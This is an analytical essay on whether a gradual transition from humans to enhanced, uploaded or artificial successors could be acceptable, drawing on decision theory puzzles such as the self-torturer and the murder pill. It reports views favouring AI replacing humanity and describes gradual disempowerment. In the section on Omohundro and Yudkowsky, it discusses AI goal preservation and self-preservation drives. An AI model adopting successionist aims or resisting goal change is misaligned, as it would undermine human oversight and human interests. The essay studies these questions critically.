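# Whether Gradual Change Can Make Human Succession Acceptable

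## What is gradual human succession, and why might it seem acceptable?

In human succession, humanity's place, numbers or control of the future pass to beings unlike present humans, whether or not anyone dies as a result. The successors might be altered humans, human minds running on computers, artificial minds with no human past, or a mixture of these. A gradual transition is a succession that happens in many steps, each small compared with the whole change. Philosophers have discussed the subject for several decades, mostly in connection with genetic enhancement and human extinction.

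It now has open supporters as well. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium held in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organized it for people interested in a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that humans would want it to take their place. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Some guests hoped to carry a version of humanity forward through longer lives, better cognition and eventually computer minds, while others wanted descendants that would leave humanity behind. One biologist proposed that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution, though only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher at a large AI company did not mind if humans died out altogether, reasoning that the machines had learned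 from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. The meeting was invitation-only, so it shows that such views have adherents in influential places, but not how many. Samuel thinks the average person would find these views repugnant.

People who recoil from both men's views could still hold a milder one. On this view, it would be a catastrophe if humans were replaced all at once, but if they slowly turned into something else, with people agreeing along the way, that might be no worse than what has happened to every earlier generation.

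### Three slow routes

People could alter themselves within a lifetime, first with drugs and implants. The most extreme change would be uploading, which means transferring a mind from a brain to a computer that emulates the brain's processing. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Finneron-Burns quotes Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, on which a successful upload preserves the original's memories, skills, values and consciousness. If an upload is the same person as the original, which philosophers dispute, then the same people exist before and after the change and can say what they think of it.

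Each generation could also differ a little from its parents. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, describes how this might happen through gene editing. Tools such as CRISPR-Cas9 can delete, replace or insert genetic material, and edits to the germline pass to later descendants. If parents make such edits for enough generations, their descendants' genomes will differ so much from ours that couples from the old and new populations could no longer have viable children, which by the usual biological test makes them separate species. Transhumanists, who favour such a programme, use "transhuman" for the intermediate stage, still close to the human but healthier, longer-lived and more able, and "posthuman" for the stage after it. Rueda points out that nobody has to aim for the posthuman stage. A supporter of enhancement may want only healthier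 children and regard the new species as a foreseen but unintended side effect. Rueda doubts that this defence works for anyone who counts the far future among the consequences of their actions.

Finally, roles and power could pass to machines while people stay biologically the same. Firms might hand over clerical work and later management, and governments might hand over drafting and later decision-making. People would still exist, perhaps comfortably, but their choices would no longer determine what happens. Some researchers call this gradual disempowerment.

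Biologists call it phyletic extinction when a species ends by evolving into another. There is no last survivor, and every animal in the line belongs to the same kind as its parents, yet the animals at the end belong to a different species from those at the start. The people who name the species partly decide where the boundary falls, because the early and late members lived at different times and nobody could test whether they would interbreed.

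Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would see nothing particularly bad in *Homo sapiens* ending this way. She quotes Bostrom, who wrote in 2013 that a change of species "need not be in any sense a catastrophe", and might be very desirable depending on what we changed into. He can say this because he defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which can include altered successors. Her own definition requires human bodies along with reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity would have ended in a world of cultured and contented uploads. Two people who both oppose human extinction can therefore disagree about whether a given succession counts as extinction, and calling it "succession" leaves that question open.

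Whether our successors are our descendants is a separate question from how gradually they replace us. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* contrasts our evolution from chimps (strictly, from an ancestor we share with them) with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. However slowly this happens, the llamas are not the chimps' descendants. Anyone who finds the first case acceptable and the second disturbing is therefore relying on something besides gradualness.

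### What "acceptable" can mean

A succession might be acceptable in any of three senses. It might be permissible, meaning that those who bring it about do no wrong. It might have a good outcome, meaning that the world afterwards is at least as good as it would otherwise have been. Or it might come about legitimately, because the people whose world it was had a proper say and nobody forced or deceived them.

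A transition can easily have a good outcome, permissible acts or a legitimate process without having all three. A dictator who sterilised humanity to make room for happier beings might produce a good outcome by an impermissible act. Finneron-Burns mentions the possibility that humans become so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence. If they took every step willingly, the process might be legitimate even though the outcome was dreadful. A transition might also involve only permissible acts, with each firm buying software and each couple having one child or none, but be of doubtful legitimacy because humanity as a whole never decided anything.

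The best-known philosophical defence of succession concerns its outcome. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that we could leave out the ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires that evolution left in us. It adds a Future Beneficence Principle, under which we ought to make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make later generations much better off, even when the choice changes who those later beings are.

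Shiller derives the principle from the widely accepted view that it is wrong to enrich ourselves now by heating the climate, even though the people who will suffer most from it will owe their existence to our decision. But if that decision determines who will exist, it makes no particular future person worse off. So the prohibition must be against choosing a lower overall level of well-being over a higher one, and Shiller finds it hard to see how that could bind us unless we also had a corresponding reason to choose the higher one. Land, energy and effort are finite, and artificial beings would turn them into more well-being than humans do. His Artificial Replacement Thesis therefore holds that once we can design creatures who have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer the extinction of the human race to make room for them.

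Shiller rules out suicide and force against the wishes of living people. Humanity could instead end because people had artificial children in place of biological ones, or because each generation was significantly smaller than the one before. He says replacement would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he does not insist that it is a duty.

So slowness plays a minor role in Shiller's argument. It keeps the burden on living people low, as his principle requires, but his reasons would be just as strong if humanity could end in comfort within a single generation. They depend on the quality of the successors' lives. He concedes that the possibility of artificial consciousness is perhaps his most controversial assumption, and he does not try to defend it properly. If it is false, the successors would feel nothing, however well designed they were, and taking a thousand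 years to replace humanity would not make that outcome better.

### One per cent a generation

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the pace of change matters a great deal. He argued this in a 2023 conversation with the economist Robin Hanson. The version in circulation is a short dialogue in *Tales from the Drift Wars* by the game designer Frank Lantz, who condensed the conversation and warned readers not to take the lines as quotations. In *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, the blog post announcing the recording, Aaronson told a reader who wanted a transcript to generate one from the video's subtitles. The wording below is therefore Lantz's, and its figure should be treated with some caution.

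Aaronson suggests that people are fine with each generation changing by 1%, even though the changes eventually add up to a very different future. An abrupt takeover concerns him much more, partly because people would have far less opportunity to influence whatever was replacing them. He compares it to an alien invasion, or to the meeting between *Homo sapiens* and earlier human species, which our ancestors interbred with a little and mostly wiped out. Hanson concluded that the problem may then have little to do with AI in particular, and that the worry is really an argument for slowing down change in general. Aaronson did not quite accept this, since he finds it hard to imagine technology advancing without ever moving towards AI. The title of Faggella's interview with Aaronson, *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*, fits the same idea, though a host's title is weak evidence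 of a guest's view.

The argument for gradual succession combines a prediction that people will tolerate small changes with a judgement that they would be right to. The 1% figure seems to make both claims look more precise than they are.

Suppose that each generation keeps 99% of the traits it inherits and replaces the rest, and that no lost trait comes back. After *n* generations the share of the original traits that survives is 0.99 to the power *n*. It reaches one half when *n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, which is about 69. At 25 years a generation that is some 1,700 years, roughly the distance between the emperor Diocletian and the present. After 100 generations 37% remains, and after about 229 generations, or 5,700 years, a tenth. Other rates give very different spans:

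| Change per generation | Generations until half remains | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 138 | about 3,500 |
| 1% | 69 | about 1,700 |
| 2% | 34 | about 860 |
| 10% | 7 | about 160 |

The total change depends on how the changes accumulate as well as how fast they happen. If each generation replaced a different hundredth of the original list of traits, none would be left after 100 generations. If the changes had no consistent direction, they would partly cancel out, just as a person who takes 100 equal steps in random directions typically ends up about ten steps from the start instead of 100. Selection and commercial demand would tend to give the changes a consistent direction.

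The calculation measures how a small rate compounds. The total change can be large even if each generation changes by only 1%, and how fast it accumulates depends on how long a generation lasts. If a generation means a new version of a machine every year, half the original is gone in 69 years, within one human life.

It doesn't measure how much of what matters has been lost, because traits are not equally important. Eye colour and the capacity to feel pain would each take up one line on the list, so a lineage could keep nearly every trait and still lose consciousness, or replace nearly all of them and keep what we care about. The list also depends on how we describe the traits. In another of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson points out that someone might accept losing a song if hip hop survives, losing hip hop if music survives, and losing music if people enjoy something equally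 difficult and expressive. He knows of no principle for deciding where to stop. A culture replaces itself within decades if we count individual songs, but perhaps it has changed very little since the Ice Age if we only count whether it has "something like music".

### The argument for gradualness

Aaronson's remark is not yet an argument. A reconstruction needs more premises than he supplied:

1. In a gradual transition, each step is small enough for the people who live through it to understand it, and to agree to it or refuse (*consent*).
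2. Each step leaves people and their institutions time to adjust before the next one arrives (*adaptation*).
3. Each generation raises, shapes and cares about the next, to which it hands over the world (*caring continuity*).
4. A step that meets these conditions is acceptable.
5. If every step in a series is acceptable, then so are the whole series and the state in which it ends.
6. Therefore a gradual transition that meets the conditions throughout is acceptable, however little the beings at its end resemble present humans.

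Gradual change doesn't guarantee any of the first three premises. Many slow changes happen without anyone being able to refuse them, and people could in principle hold a referendum on a sudden replacement. But gradual change lets people draw on experience when they consent, because they see how one step turned out before they take the next.

Hanson told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in Lantz's paraphrase, that he did not expect change to outrun our ability to adapt. Mowshowitz thought that ability was already borderline and asked who "we" were. Hanson answered that "we" meant whoever the dominant actors in the economy are. On that reading, machines that had already taken over the economy could satisfy the second premise while humans struggled to adapt.

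Caring continuity is most plausible for biological children. Hanson extends it to AI systems, which he regards as our descendants because they would inherit our culture. He thinks we should leave them free to use that inheritance as they choose, as we would our grandchildren. Mowshowitz replied that there is a broad range between being sad about how a grandchild uses a fortune and wishing the grandchild had never been born. Raising one's successors is also not enough without the caring, as the case of the chimps who raised the llamas shows.

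Even when consent, adaptation and caring continuity are all present, they support different senses of "acceptable". Consent bears on whether the change is legitimate. Adaptation limits the harm along the way, which helps make the steps permissible. Caring continuity gives some reason to expect a good outcome, because people who care about their successors try to pass on what they think is worth having, but it does not guarantee one.

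The opposing worry is mainly about the fifth premise. The first four yield *stepwise endorsement*, meaning that the people who live through each step approve of it compared with the step before. The conclusion requires *endorsement of the whole*, which is approval of the end state, or of the entire path, compared with the starting point. People may judge by different values at the start of the transition, during it and at its end (the initial, intermediate and final standpoints). A long series of small approvals could lead to an outcome that nobody at the start would have approved of with full information and careful thought (*reflective endorsement*), and perhaps nobody along the way ever compares the end with the start. The standard of judgement may also change through value drift, which is change in what people or societies value that does not come from reasons they would accept. Hanson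 expects human values to keep changing, with or without AI.

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* calls the bad version of gradual succession a *whimper*. The paper sorts the ways humanity could lose its future into four classes. Bangs are sudden disasters. In crunches, humanity survives but never develops further. In shrieks, a narrow and undesirable form of posthuman life prevails. In whimpers, a posthuman civilisation arises but develops in a direction that gradually and irrevocably causes the things we value to disappear, or to survive on only a tiny fraction of the scale they could have had. This can happen without war or malice. One of Bostrom's examples is a race to colonise space, in which selection favours those who spend everything they have on further colonising and nothing on what made life worth living.

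So the same philosopher who can accept the end of *Homo sapiens* by transformation also counts a slow transformation among the existential risks. For him the difference is in what survives, and we can't tell that from the pace of change. A defender of gradual change can answer that people who watch every step would notice the loss of what they value and stop, which is plausible as long as they still value it.

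## Can steps that are each acceptable lead to a result that is not?

One version of the fifth premise, that a series of acceptable steps is acceptable as a whole, has a short proof, though the premise is easy to doubt. Call the starting state S0 and the later states S1, S2 and so on up to S*n*. Suppose that everyone affected prefers each state to the one before it, and that their preferences are *transitive*, which means that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Then everyone prefers S2 to S0, because they prefer S2 to S1 and S1 to S0. They also prefer S3 to S2, so they prefer S3 to S0. The same reasoning applies to each later state, so everyone prefers the final state, S*n*, to S0.

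The proof needs more than transitivity. Preferences must stay fixed, since otherwise people at the fiftieth step might rank S0 above S1 after all. People must know what each state is really like, they must all agree to every step, and the same people must be present throughout. So if a gradual transition goes wrong by the lights of everyone involved, at least one of these things must have happened:

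1. People's preferences were not transitive.
2. Their values changed along the way, as they would if someone took a pill that made them want to commit murder.
3. Their agreement was partial or ill-informed. A run of majority votes, for example, can end in a state that every voter likes less than the first.
4. The set of people changed.

The discussion below covers these four failures. Values and populations change over many generations, but the discussion begins with transitivity because its failure could ruin a transition even for a fixed group of immortals who knew everything relevant and never changed their minds.

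The proof also concerns steps that people *prefer*, and people accept many changes they don't consider improvements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Kay, who slightly prefers a seven-day beach holiday with her children to a six-day one. She finds neither holiday better than, worse than, or exactly equal to a two-month painting course. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Kay could reasonably swap the seven-day holiday for the course, and later swap the course for the six-day holiday. Each trade would be acceptable, but together they would leave her with one less day at the beach. A lineage could lose something in the same way if it traded a human capacity for a very different posthuman one, and later traded that for a weaker version of the original.

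### The self-torturer

More surprisingly, a series of steps can end badly even when each one looks like a definite gain. The philosopher Warren Quinn described such a case in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a portable device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try out any settings he likes before the dial returns to where it was. He then either leaves it there or advances it by one, and for each advance he gets $10,000. He can never turn it back. Quinn assumes that the man cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings but can feel it between distant ones, and that he would be in agony at the top.

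If the man advances every week, he ends up with $10 million and would gladly give it all back to return to 0. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, notes that the pain need not be especially intense at any moment for him to want this, because it would last for the rest of his life.

He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences form a loop, so the proof does not apply to him. He meets its other requirements, since he is one person with constant values and all the facts. He also does not seem foolish. Quinn thought that most of us are like him in some way. One more bite of food, for example, gives us pleasure without visibly changing our figure, but a great many bites do change it.

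Decision theorists usually regard intransitive preferences as irrational. Someone who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a dollar for each swap and end up with the computer he started with, three dollars poorer. But this doesn't settle which of his preferences the self-torturer should give up. White distinguishes explaining what would be wrong with going all the way to 1,000 from explaining how it could be reasonable to stop at, say, 300, when 301 offers another $10,000 for no noticeable extra pain. Opponents of gradual succession have the same two tasks. They have to show that the final state is bad and also justify turning down, at some point, an improvement that looks harmless.

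### The heap

The puzzle resembles an ancient one called the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away never turns a heap into something else. Applied repeatedly, these claims imply that five grains make a heap. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, calls the claim that one grain never matters a *tolerance principle*, and reports that philosophers widely agree that such principles are false, however compelling they sound, but disagree about why. Some hold that there is an exact smallest heap and that we don't know its size. Others hold that our use of the word has never fixed a number, so it is indeterminate which grain makes the difference.

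Someone looking at a sandpile can call it borderline and walk away, but the self-torturer has to either advance the dial or leave it. He also has to decide each week whether a little extra pain is worth $10,000, which involves more than sorting pains into bearable and unbearable ones. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think the puzzle comes from this comparison, and that the sorites therefore doesn't explain it. Elson answers that the comparison is vague as well. Early turns of the dial are clearly worth taking, late ones clearly are not, and somewhere between them it is unclear. The principle "if this turn is worth it, so is the next" would then be false, like other tolerance principles.

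### Deciding in advance where to stop

Quinn advised picking a sensible stopping point in advance and keeping to it. Suppose the man picks 300. When he gets there, 301 will look better, but he knew from the start that it would. Quinn held that "a reasonable strategy that correctly anticipated all facts (including facts about preferences) still binds".

In *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (2020), the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou points out that this conflicts with the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, under which nobody should pass up an available option that they prefer all things considered. At 300, the man could still go up to 301 and stop there, and he prefers to. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Tenenbaum and Raffman consider a woman who plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26. She is richer and feels no different, so it is hard to say what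 she did wrong.

The philosopher Michael Bratman defended such plans by arguing that anyone who breaks one should expect to continue all the way to the top. Tenenbaum and Raffman see no reason why a rational person would expect that, because the top is plainly unacceptable. Their reply works better for an ideally rational person than for a society. A country that has broken one limit on what it will hand over to machines has some evidence about whether it will keep to the next.

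White raises a more relevant difficulty, which is that the man might never make a plan. He might assume that he will stop before the pain gets too bad, keep taking the money, and end up at 1,000. He would have broken no resolution, but he would plainly have gone wrong. White therefore judges his choices by the plans that would have been reasonable at the start, whether or not he adopted one. Humanity has never adopted a plan for how far to change itself, so Quinn's solution offers little help with an unplanned succession. On White's view, we could still criticise a later generation for a step that no reasonable initial plan would have allowed. But the self-torturer's hypothetical plan serves preferences that he still has at setting 300, while a generation born long after the start might not share the preferences that its ancestors' plan would have served.

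### Counting small costs

Another response, from Arntzenius and McCarthy's *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), is that some steps must make a real difference to the pain the self-torturer should expect. In their version of the case, as Tenenbaum and Raffman set it out, a woman tries each setting many times during a trial period, describes it in terms such as "not painful", "slightly painful" or "moderately painful", and then gets a report of how often she used each description. The first and last settings feel different, so the frequencies must differ between some neighbouring settings. She might call one setting slightly painful 96.3% of the time and moderately painful 3.7% of the time, and the next one 96% and 4%. She could not detect this difference in any single comparison, but it is evidence that the higher setting hurts more on average.

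If we count the small harms and can put pain and money on one scale, the value of going from 0 to 1,000 is the sum of the values of the thousand steps. If that total is negative, at least one step must have been a mistake, however harmless it looked.

Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2006), go further and argue that Quinn's description contradicts itself. By their definition, two settings "feel the same" when a person's reports of discomfort would have the same distribution at both. If each setting felt the same as the next, then 1,000, which Quinn describes as agony, would feel the same as 0. The argument doesn't require unlimited powers of perception. If we raise the voltage in tiny steps, even a meter that shows only whole kilovolts will change from 0 to 1 at one of those steps.

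They also explain why the impossible dial is so easy to imagine. Someone going back and forth between settings 750 and 751 might be unable to tell them apart, yet give different reports when she comes to each directly from 0. Or she might always remember the previous setting as being like the present one, and so think that nothing has changed. A society that judges each change against its memory of a few years earlier could make both errors. Asking the same survey questions for a century might reveal a loss that no one had felt.

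Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer might care only about how she feels now, however she would describe the feeling on other occasions. Their better objection concerns a smoker. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing the mutation that leads to cancer. Then the hundredth cigarette is no worse a bet than the first, and no particular cigarette can be singled out as the one not worth smoking. Standard theory seems to imply that a smoker with stable preferences should either never smoke or never stop, yet someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems rational.

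Succession might carry risks like the smoker's. If each step had an independent 1% chance of destroying something essential, such as consciousness, the risk would compound as Aaronson's 1% changes do. The chance of getting through 69 steps safely would be only about a half, though no generation would face worse odds than the first. A defender of the standard theory can answer that a 1% chance of losing everything that matters is very bad, so the first generation was probably wrong to treat it as negligible and go ahead. That seems right when the stakes are so high, but it doesn't help with the smoker.

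### Ignoring what looks similar

A weaker form of Quinn's puzzle remains if each turn of the dial hurts slightly more but the $10,000 still seems well worth it. Voorhoeve and Binmore attribute this judgement to a mental shortcut in which people ignore a slight difference between two options in one respect and decide by a clear difference in another.

A recruiter who works this way can make choices that form a loop. Suppose Xavier scores 2 for intelligence and 6 for experience, Yusuf 3 and 4, and Zoe 4 and 2. The recruiter ignores any difference of one point, and goes by intelligence when the candidates differ by more than one point on both scores. She picks Xavier over Yusuf and Yusuf over Zoe because of their experience, and then picks Zoe over Xavier because of her intelligence. The psychologist Amos Tversky got experimental subjects to choose in similar loops. When he told them about it,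 they typically thought they had made a mistake.

The shortcut saves effort and usually does no harm. It fails when the more important quality changes by small amounts, each paired with an obvious gain in something else. This could easily happen as people hand over roles to machines. For example, a new system might save a department a lot of work while leaving officials with only slightly less control than before.

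Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest comparing each option with a distant baseline instead of with its neighbour. Their character Alice asks how much money she would need at setting 0 to be as well off as at some other setting. For setting 11 the answer might be $60,000. For setting 749, she might pay up to $50,000 to avoid moving there, in which case 11 is better than 749. Each setting gets a single number, so the ranking can't form a loop. She can then repeat the exercise from setting 1,000 to see whether the ranking stays the same.

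For humanity, this would mean comparing every proposed change with the starting point as well as with the latest version of human life. This is the easiest solution to put into practice. But the two comparisons might produce different rankings, and then Alice has to decide which of her judgements she trusts more. She can do so because she is the same person at both ends of the dial, whereas if different beings live at the start and end of a transition, each may trust its own judgement.

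### Aims without a threshold

Arntzenius and McCarthy try to preserve the standard theory of rational choice, and so do Voorhoeve and Binmore. Tenenbaum and Raffman think the theory leaves out an ordinary kind of aim, which they call a *vague project*. Someone writing a book has to spend many hours at her desk, but she can miss any particular hour. On any given Sunday she could read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but if she reasoned this way every time, she would never finish it.

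They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even though none of the choices in it is. Living a relatively pain-free life is a vague project, so the self-torturer must stop somewhere acceptable but needn't stop at any particular setting. At each setting apart from the earliest, where stopping would defeat her other aim of making money, she has permission to stop even if one more turn, considered on its own, would be better. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, also argues that advancing could always be the best option by the self-torturer's own preferences without always being what she ought to do.

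If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, the fifth premise of the argument for gradual succession is false. Every step could be rational and the whole series irrational, so critics would not have to identify a step that went wrong. A generation could also refuse a harmless-looking change to keep human life going, just as the writer can put down her newspaper. Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac who forgets each earlier turn of the dial, thinks his pain comes from an accident, and doesn't expect another offer. He too ends up in agony, but he doesn't seem irrational. Generations that knew little of earlier changes and expected no more would be in his position.

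Chappell's blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that our interest in avoiding pain is graded and not vague. We don't want to get below some blurry threshold of pain, we just want less of it. Elson makes a similar distinction and builds a model on it. In the model each setting adds 5 units of value in money, and the cost of the pain is roughly 1.33 raised to the power of the setting. His formula gives these figures:

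| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

The self-torturer should stop at 10. Real preferences are less exact than this, so in practice she could reasonably stop anywhere in a range around 10. The first step too far makes her worse off by less than one unit, which she could easily overlook. At 15 she is still slightly better off than at 0, even though each of the last five steps made her worse off. So a final state could be better than the starting point and still be well past the best place to stop.

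Elson contrasts the self-torturer with Richard Tuck's shepherd, who wants to build a cairn by nightfall. No single stone seems to make the difference between a cairn and a pile, so he keeps putting off the work. After a certain hour he can't finish in time, and carrying stones is pointless because half a cairn is no use to him. The self-torturer always has a reason to stop, however far she has gone, since more pain is always worse. If we value being human as the shepherd values his cairn, all or nothing, then once we have lost it we have no reason to hold on to what remains. If we value it by degrees, as she values freedom from pain, it is never too late to stop.

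Elson admits that he has not solved Quinn's original puzzle. Pain is bad because of how it feels, so if an increase were imperceptible, it is hard to see what could justify turning down $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore's argument that no such dial could exist solves this problem, provided we accept their account of what makes two settings feel the same. Together the two papers make a good case that the self-torturer makes a mistake at some particular step, or at least somewhere in a borderline zone. The example of the smoker remains the best reason to think that Tenenbaum and Raffman are at least partly right.

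### When nobody is in conflict

Andreou had already applied the puzzle to a collective in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005). Andreou argues that when each act has a negligible effect, even a unified collective can bring about destruction by following its own informed preferences, provided they are intransitive. Environmental damage therefore doesn't require the conflict often used to explain it, in which each person enjoys the benefits of polluting and leaves most of the harm to others. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) gives Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example of driving a gas-guzzling car for fun. Each drive, whoever takes it, brings some pleasure and normally does no meaningful harm.

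Competition can push firms and states to hand over work to machines, since one that refuses may lose out to one that doesn't. If Andreou is right, ending the competition might not be enough to prevent a succession that nobody wants. A world government that cared about everyone could approve each handover for its benefits and arrive at a state it would never have chosen from the full range of possibilities. Arntzenius and McCarthy, who apply their argument to groups as well, would reply that a government that counted the small losses would find out when to stop. So Andreou's warning applies most clearly to a collective that ignores small losses.

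In *The good, the bad, and the trivial*, Andreou considers how to describe what someone is doing at a given moment so that its connection with serious damage is clear. A council that buys software to write its minutes may be doing only that. But if it also expects to buy software to draft its policies, and then software to choose between them, "handing over the government of the town" might be an equally accurate description of what it is doing now.

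### No sharp line

A defender of gradual succession might argue that if nobody can say at which step humanity would be lost, then perhaps it is never lost. This is the heap argument again, and it relies on a tolerance principle such as "the child of human parents is always human", which would make our most distant descendants human whatever they had become. The principle may be false at some point that we can't identify, or it may be indeterminate where it fails. Either way, it doesn't follow that the beings at the end are like those at the start. Similarly, setting 1,000 is not like setting 0, even though no one can name the setting at which the pain became too much.

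Hanson's question about where to stop between losing a song and losing music can be answered the same way. There may be no principle that picks out an exact stopping point, so people may have to choose one somewhat arbitrarily. The self-torturer has the same problem, and going on to 1,000 would still be a mistake.

The lack of a clear line doesn't do much to support critics of gradual change either. A dial could *relieve* pain by imperceptible amounts, and someone who turned it a thousand times would go from agony to comfort without ever noticing an improvement. To find out whether a transition is like that dial or Quinn's, we have to compare its beginning and end directly.

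## What if each step changes the values of those who decide the next?

The self-torturer keeps the same values as he turns up the dial, so at the top setting he would gladly pay to go back. Someone whose values change along the way may end up somewhere just as bad and be pleased about it. The usual illustration is Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows what the pill does and refuses it, because he would go on to kill people if he took it, and he doesn't now want them dead. The later Gandhi would be content with his new life, but that gives the present Gandhi no reason to take the pill.

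The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues used it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) to explain why an AI that could rewrite its own software might still keep its goals. They thought most goals would survive the rewriting if the AI could correctly predict how each change would affect it.

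The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument a general form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An agent chooses the action it expects to serve its goal best. Changing the goal is one of the actions open to it, but it can judge that change only by its current goal, and by that standard a future spent pursuing something else almost always looks worse. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist talks it into burning them. The agent would then harm its original goal more than if it had switched itself off.

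But an agent's present goals sometimes give it a reason to change them. Omohundro mentions an agent that adds a taste for revenge to its goals and tells its rivals, so that they leave it alone. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a very poor system that accepts payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated one that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, erratio (2010) imagines that Gandhi is the only person able to kill a researcher who is about to complete a catastrophic AI, and asks whether it would be ethical to force the pill on him. Gandhi might take it willingly if he wants as few people as possible to die, but he would have no reason to if what matters to him is that he never kills.

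So the goal-preservation argument predicts that people will refuse a change when they can see that it would defeat what they care about, but it predicts much less about changes that are small or come with a payment.

### A million dollars a pill

The blogger Scott Alexander combined the two in 2012, in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. In his example, Gandhi would turn down $1 million to become a murderer. But suppose he is offered $1 million to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives, so he accepts. He then gets the same offer again and again.

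Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi, after sober thought, would settle for five pills and $5 million, because at 95% he can still be sure of living by his ideals. But the choice about the sixth pill falls to 95-Gandhi, who cares slightly less about pacifism and doesn't think dropping to 90% would be a disaster. If each Gandhi is comfortable becoming up to 5% more murderous, 95-Gandhi takes five more pills, 90-Gandhi does the same, and so on until he is rampaging through Delhi.

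Each Gandhi in this story can rank all the levels consistently, unlike the self-torturer, whose preferences are circular. But the ranking changes from one Gandhi to the next, and that is enough to produce a series in which each Gandhi endorses the step he takes, though the first would have been horrified by the result.

Alexander's remedy is a *Schelling fence*, a stopping point that someone chooses in advance and treats as binding, so that later selves do not move it. It is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on the same option without discussing it because it stands out. The original Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. 95-Gandhi would want to move the fence to 90 and swear a new oath there,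 so the threat works only if the possessions are worth more to him than the $5 million he would expect from five more pills.

### Reasoning back from the last pill

Gandhi may be able to stop without an oath or a friend, if he can foresee what his later selves will do. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Alexander's post. It assumes that:

- reluctance falls by exactly one point per pill, from 100 to 0, and the offers end at 0;
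- each Gandhi cares only about where he will finally stop, accepts any stopping place up to five points below his own level, and within that range prefers more money;
- no sum would persuade him to end up lower than that;
- he is free to refuse, and knows that all his later selves have the same tolerance and reason as he does.

Start at the bottom. A Gandhi at level 1 takes the last pill, since that costs him only one point. At 2, he knows that taking a pill means ending up at 0, a fall of two points, and he accepts that too. The same goes for levels 3, 4 and 5. At 6, one more pill would put him at 5, and 5-Gandhi would carry on to 0. That would be a fall of six points, which is more than he can accept, so he refuses. A Gandhi at 7 can therefore take a pill safely, knowing that he will stop at 6. The pattern repeats every six levels:

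| Current level | Where one more pill would finally lead | Total fall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | takes it |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | refuses |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | takes it |
| 11 | 6 | 5 | takes it |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | refuses |
| 96 | 90 | 6 | refuses |
| 97 | 96 | 1 | takes it |
| 100 | 96 | 4 | takes it |

The stable points are the multiples of 6, and the highest one Gandhi can reach from 100 is 96. More generally, if he tolerates a fall of *m* steps, the stable points lie *m* + 1 steps apart, counting up from the bottom.

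A short-sighted Gandhi, who at each stage plans to stop five points lower but never does, ends at 0 with $100 million. A Gandhi with a fence at 95 gets $5 million. A Gandhi who reasons backwards stops at 96 with $4 million. He would like the fifth pill, which would still leave him within the original Gandhi's limit, but he knows that 95-Gandhi would carry on to 90. An enforceable oath to stop at 95 would be worth $1 million to him.

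This result is better for defenders of gradual change than the slide to 0. Each Gandhi takes a pill only after working out where it will eventually lead, so nobody in the chain, including the original, ends up lower than he was willing to go. If people correctly foresee all later steps and can refuse, their approval of each step carries over to the whole change. The slide to 0 happens only if people's values change and they also fail to foresee where the steps lead.

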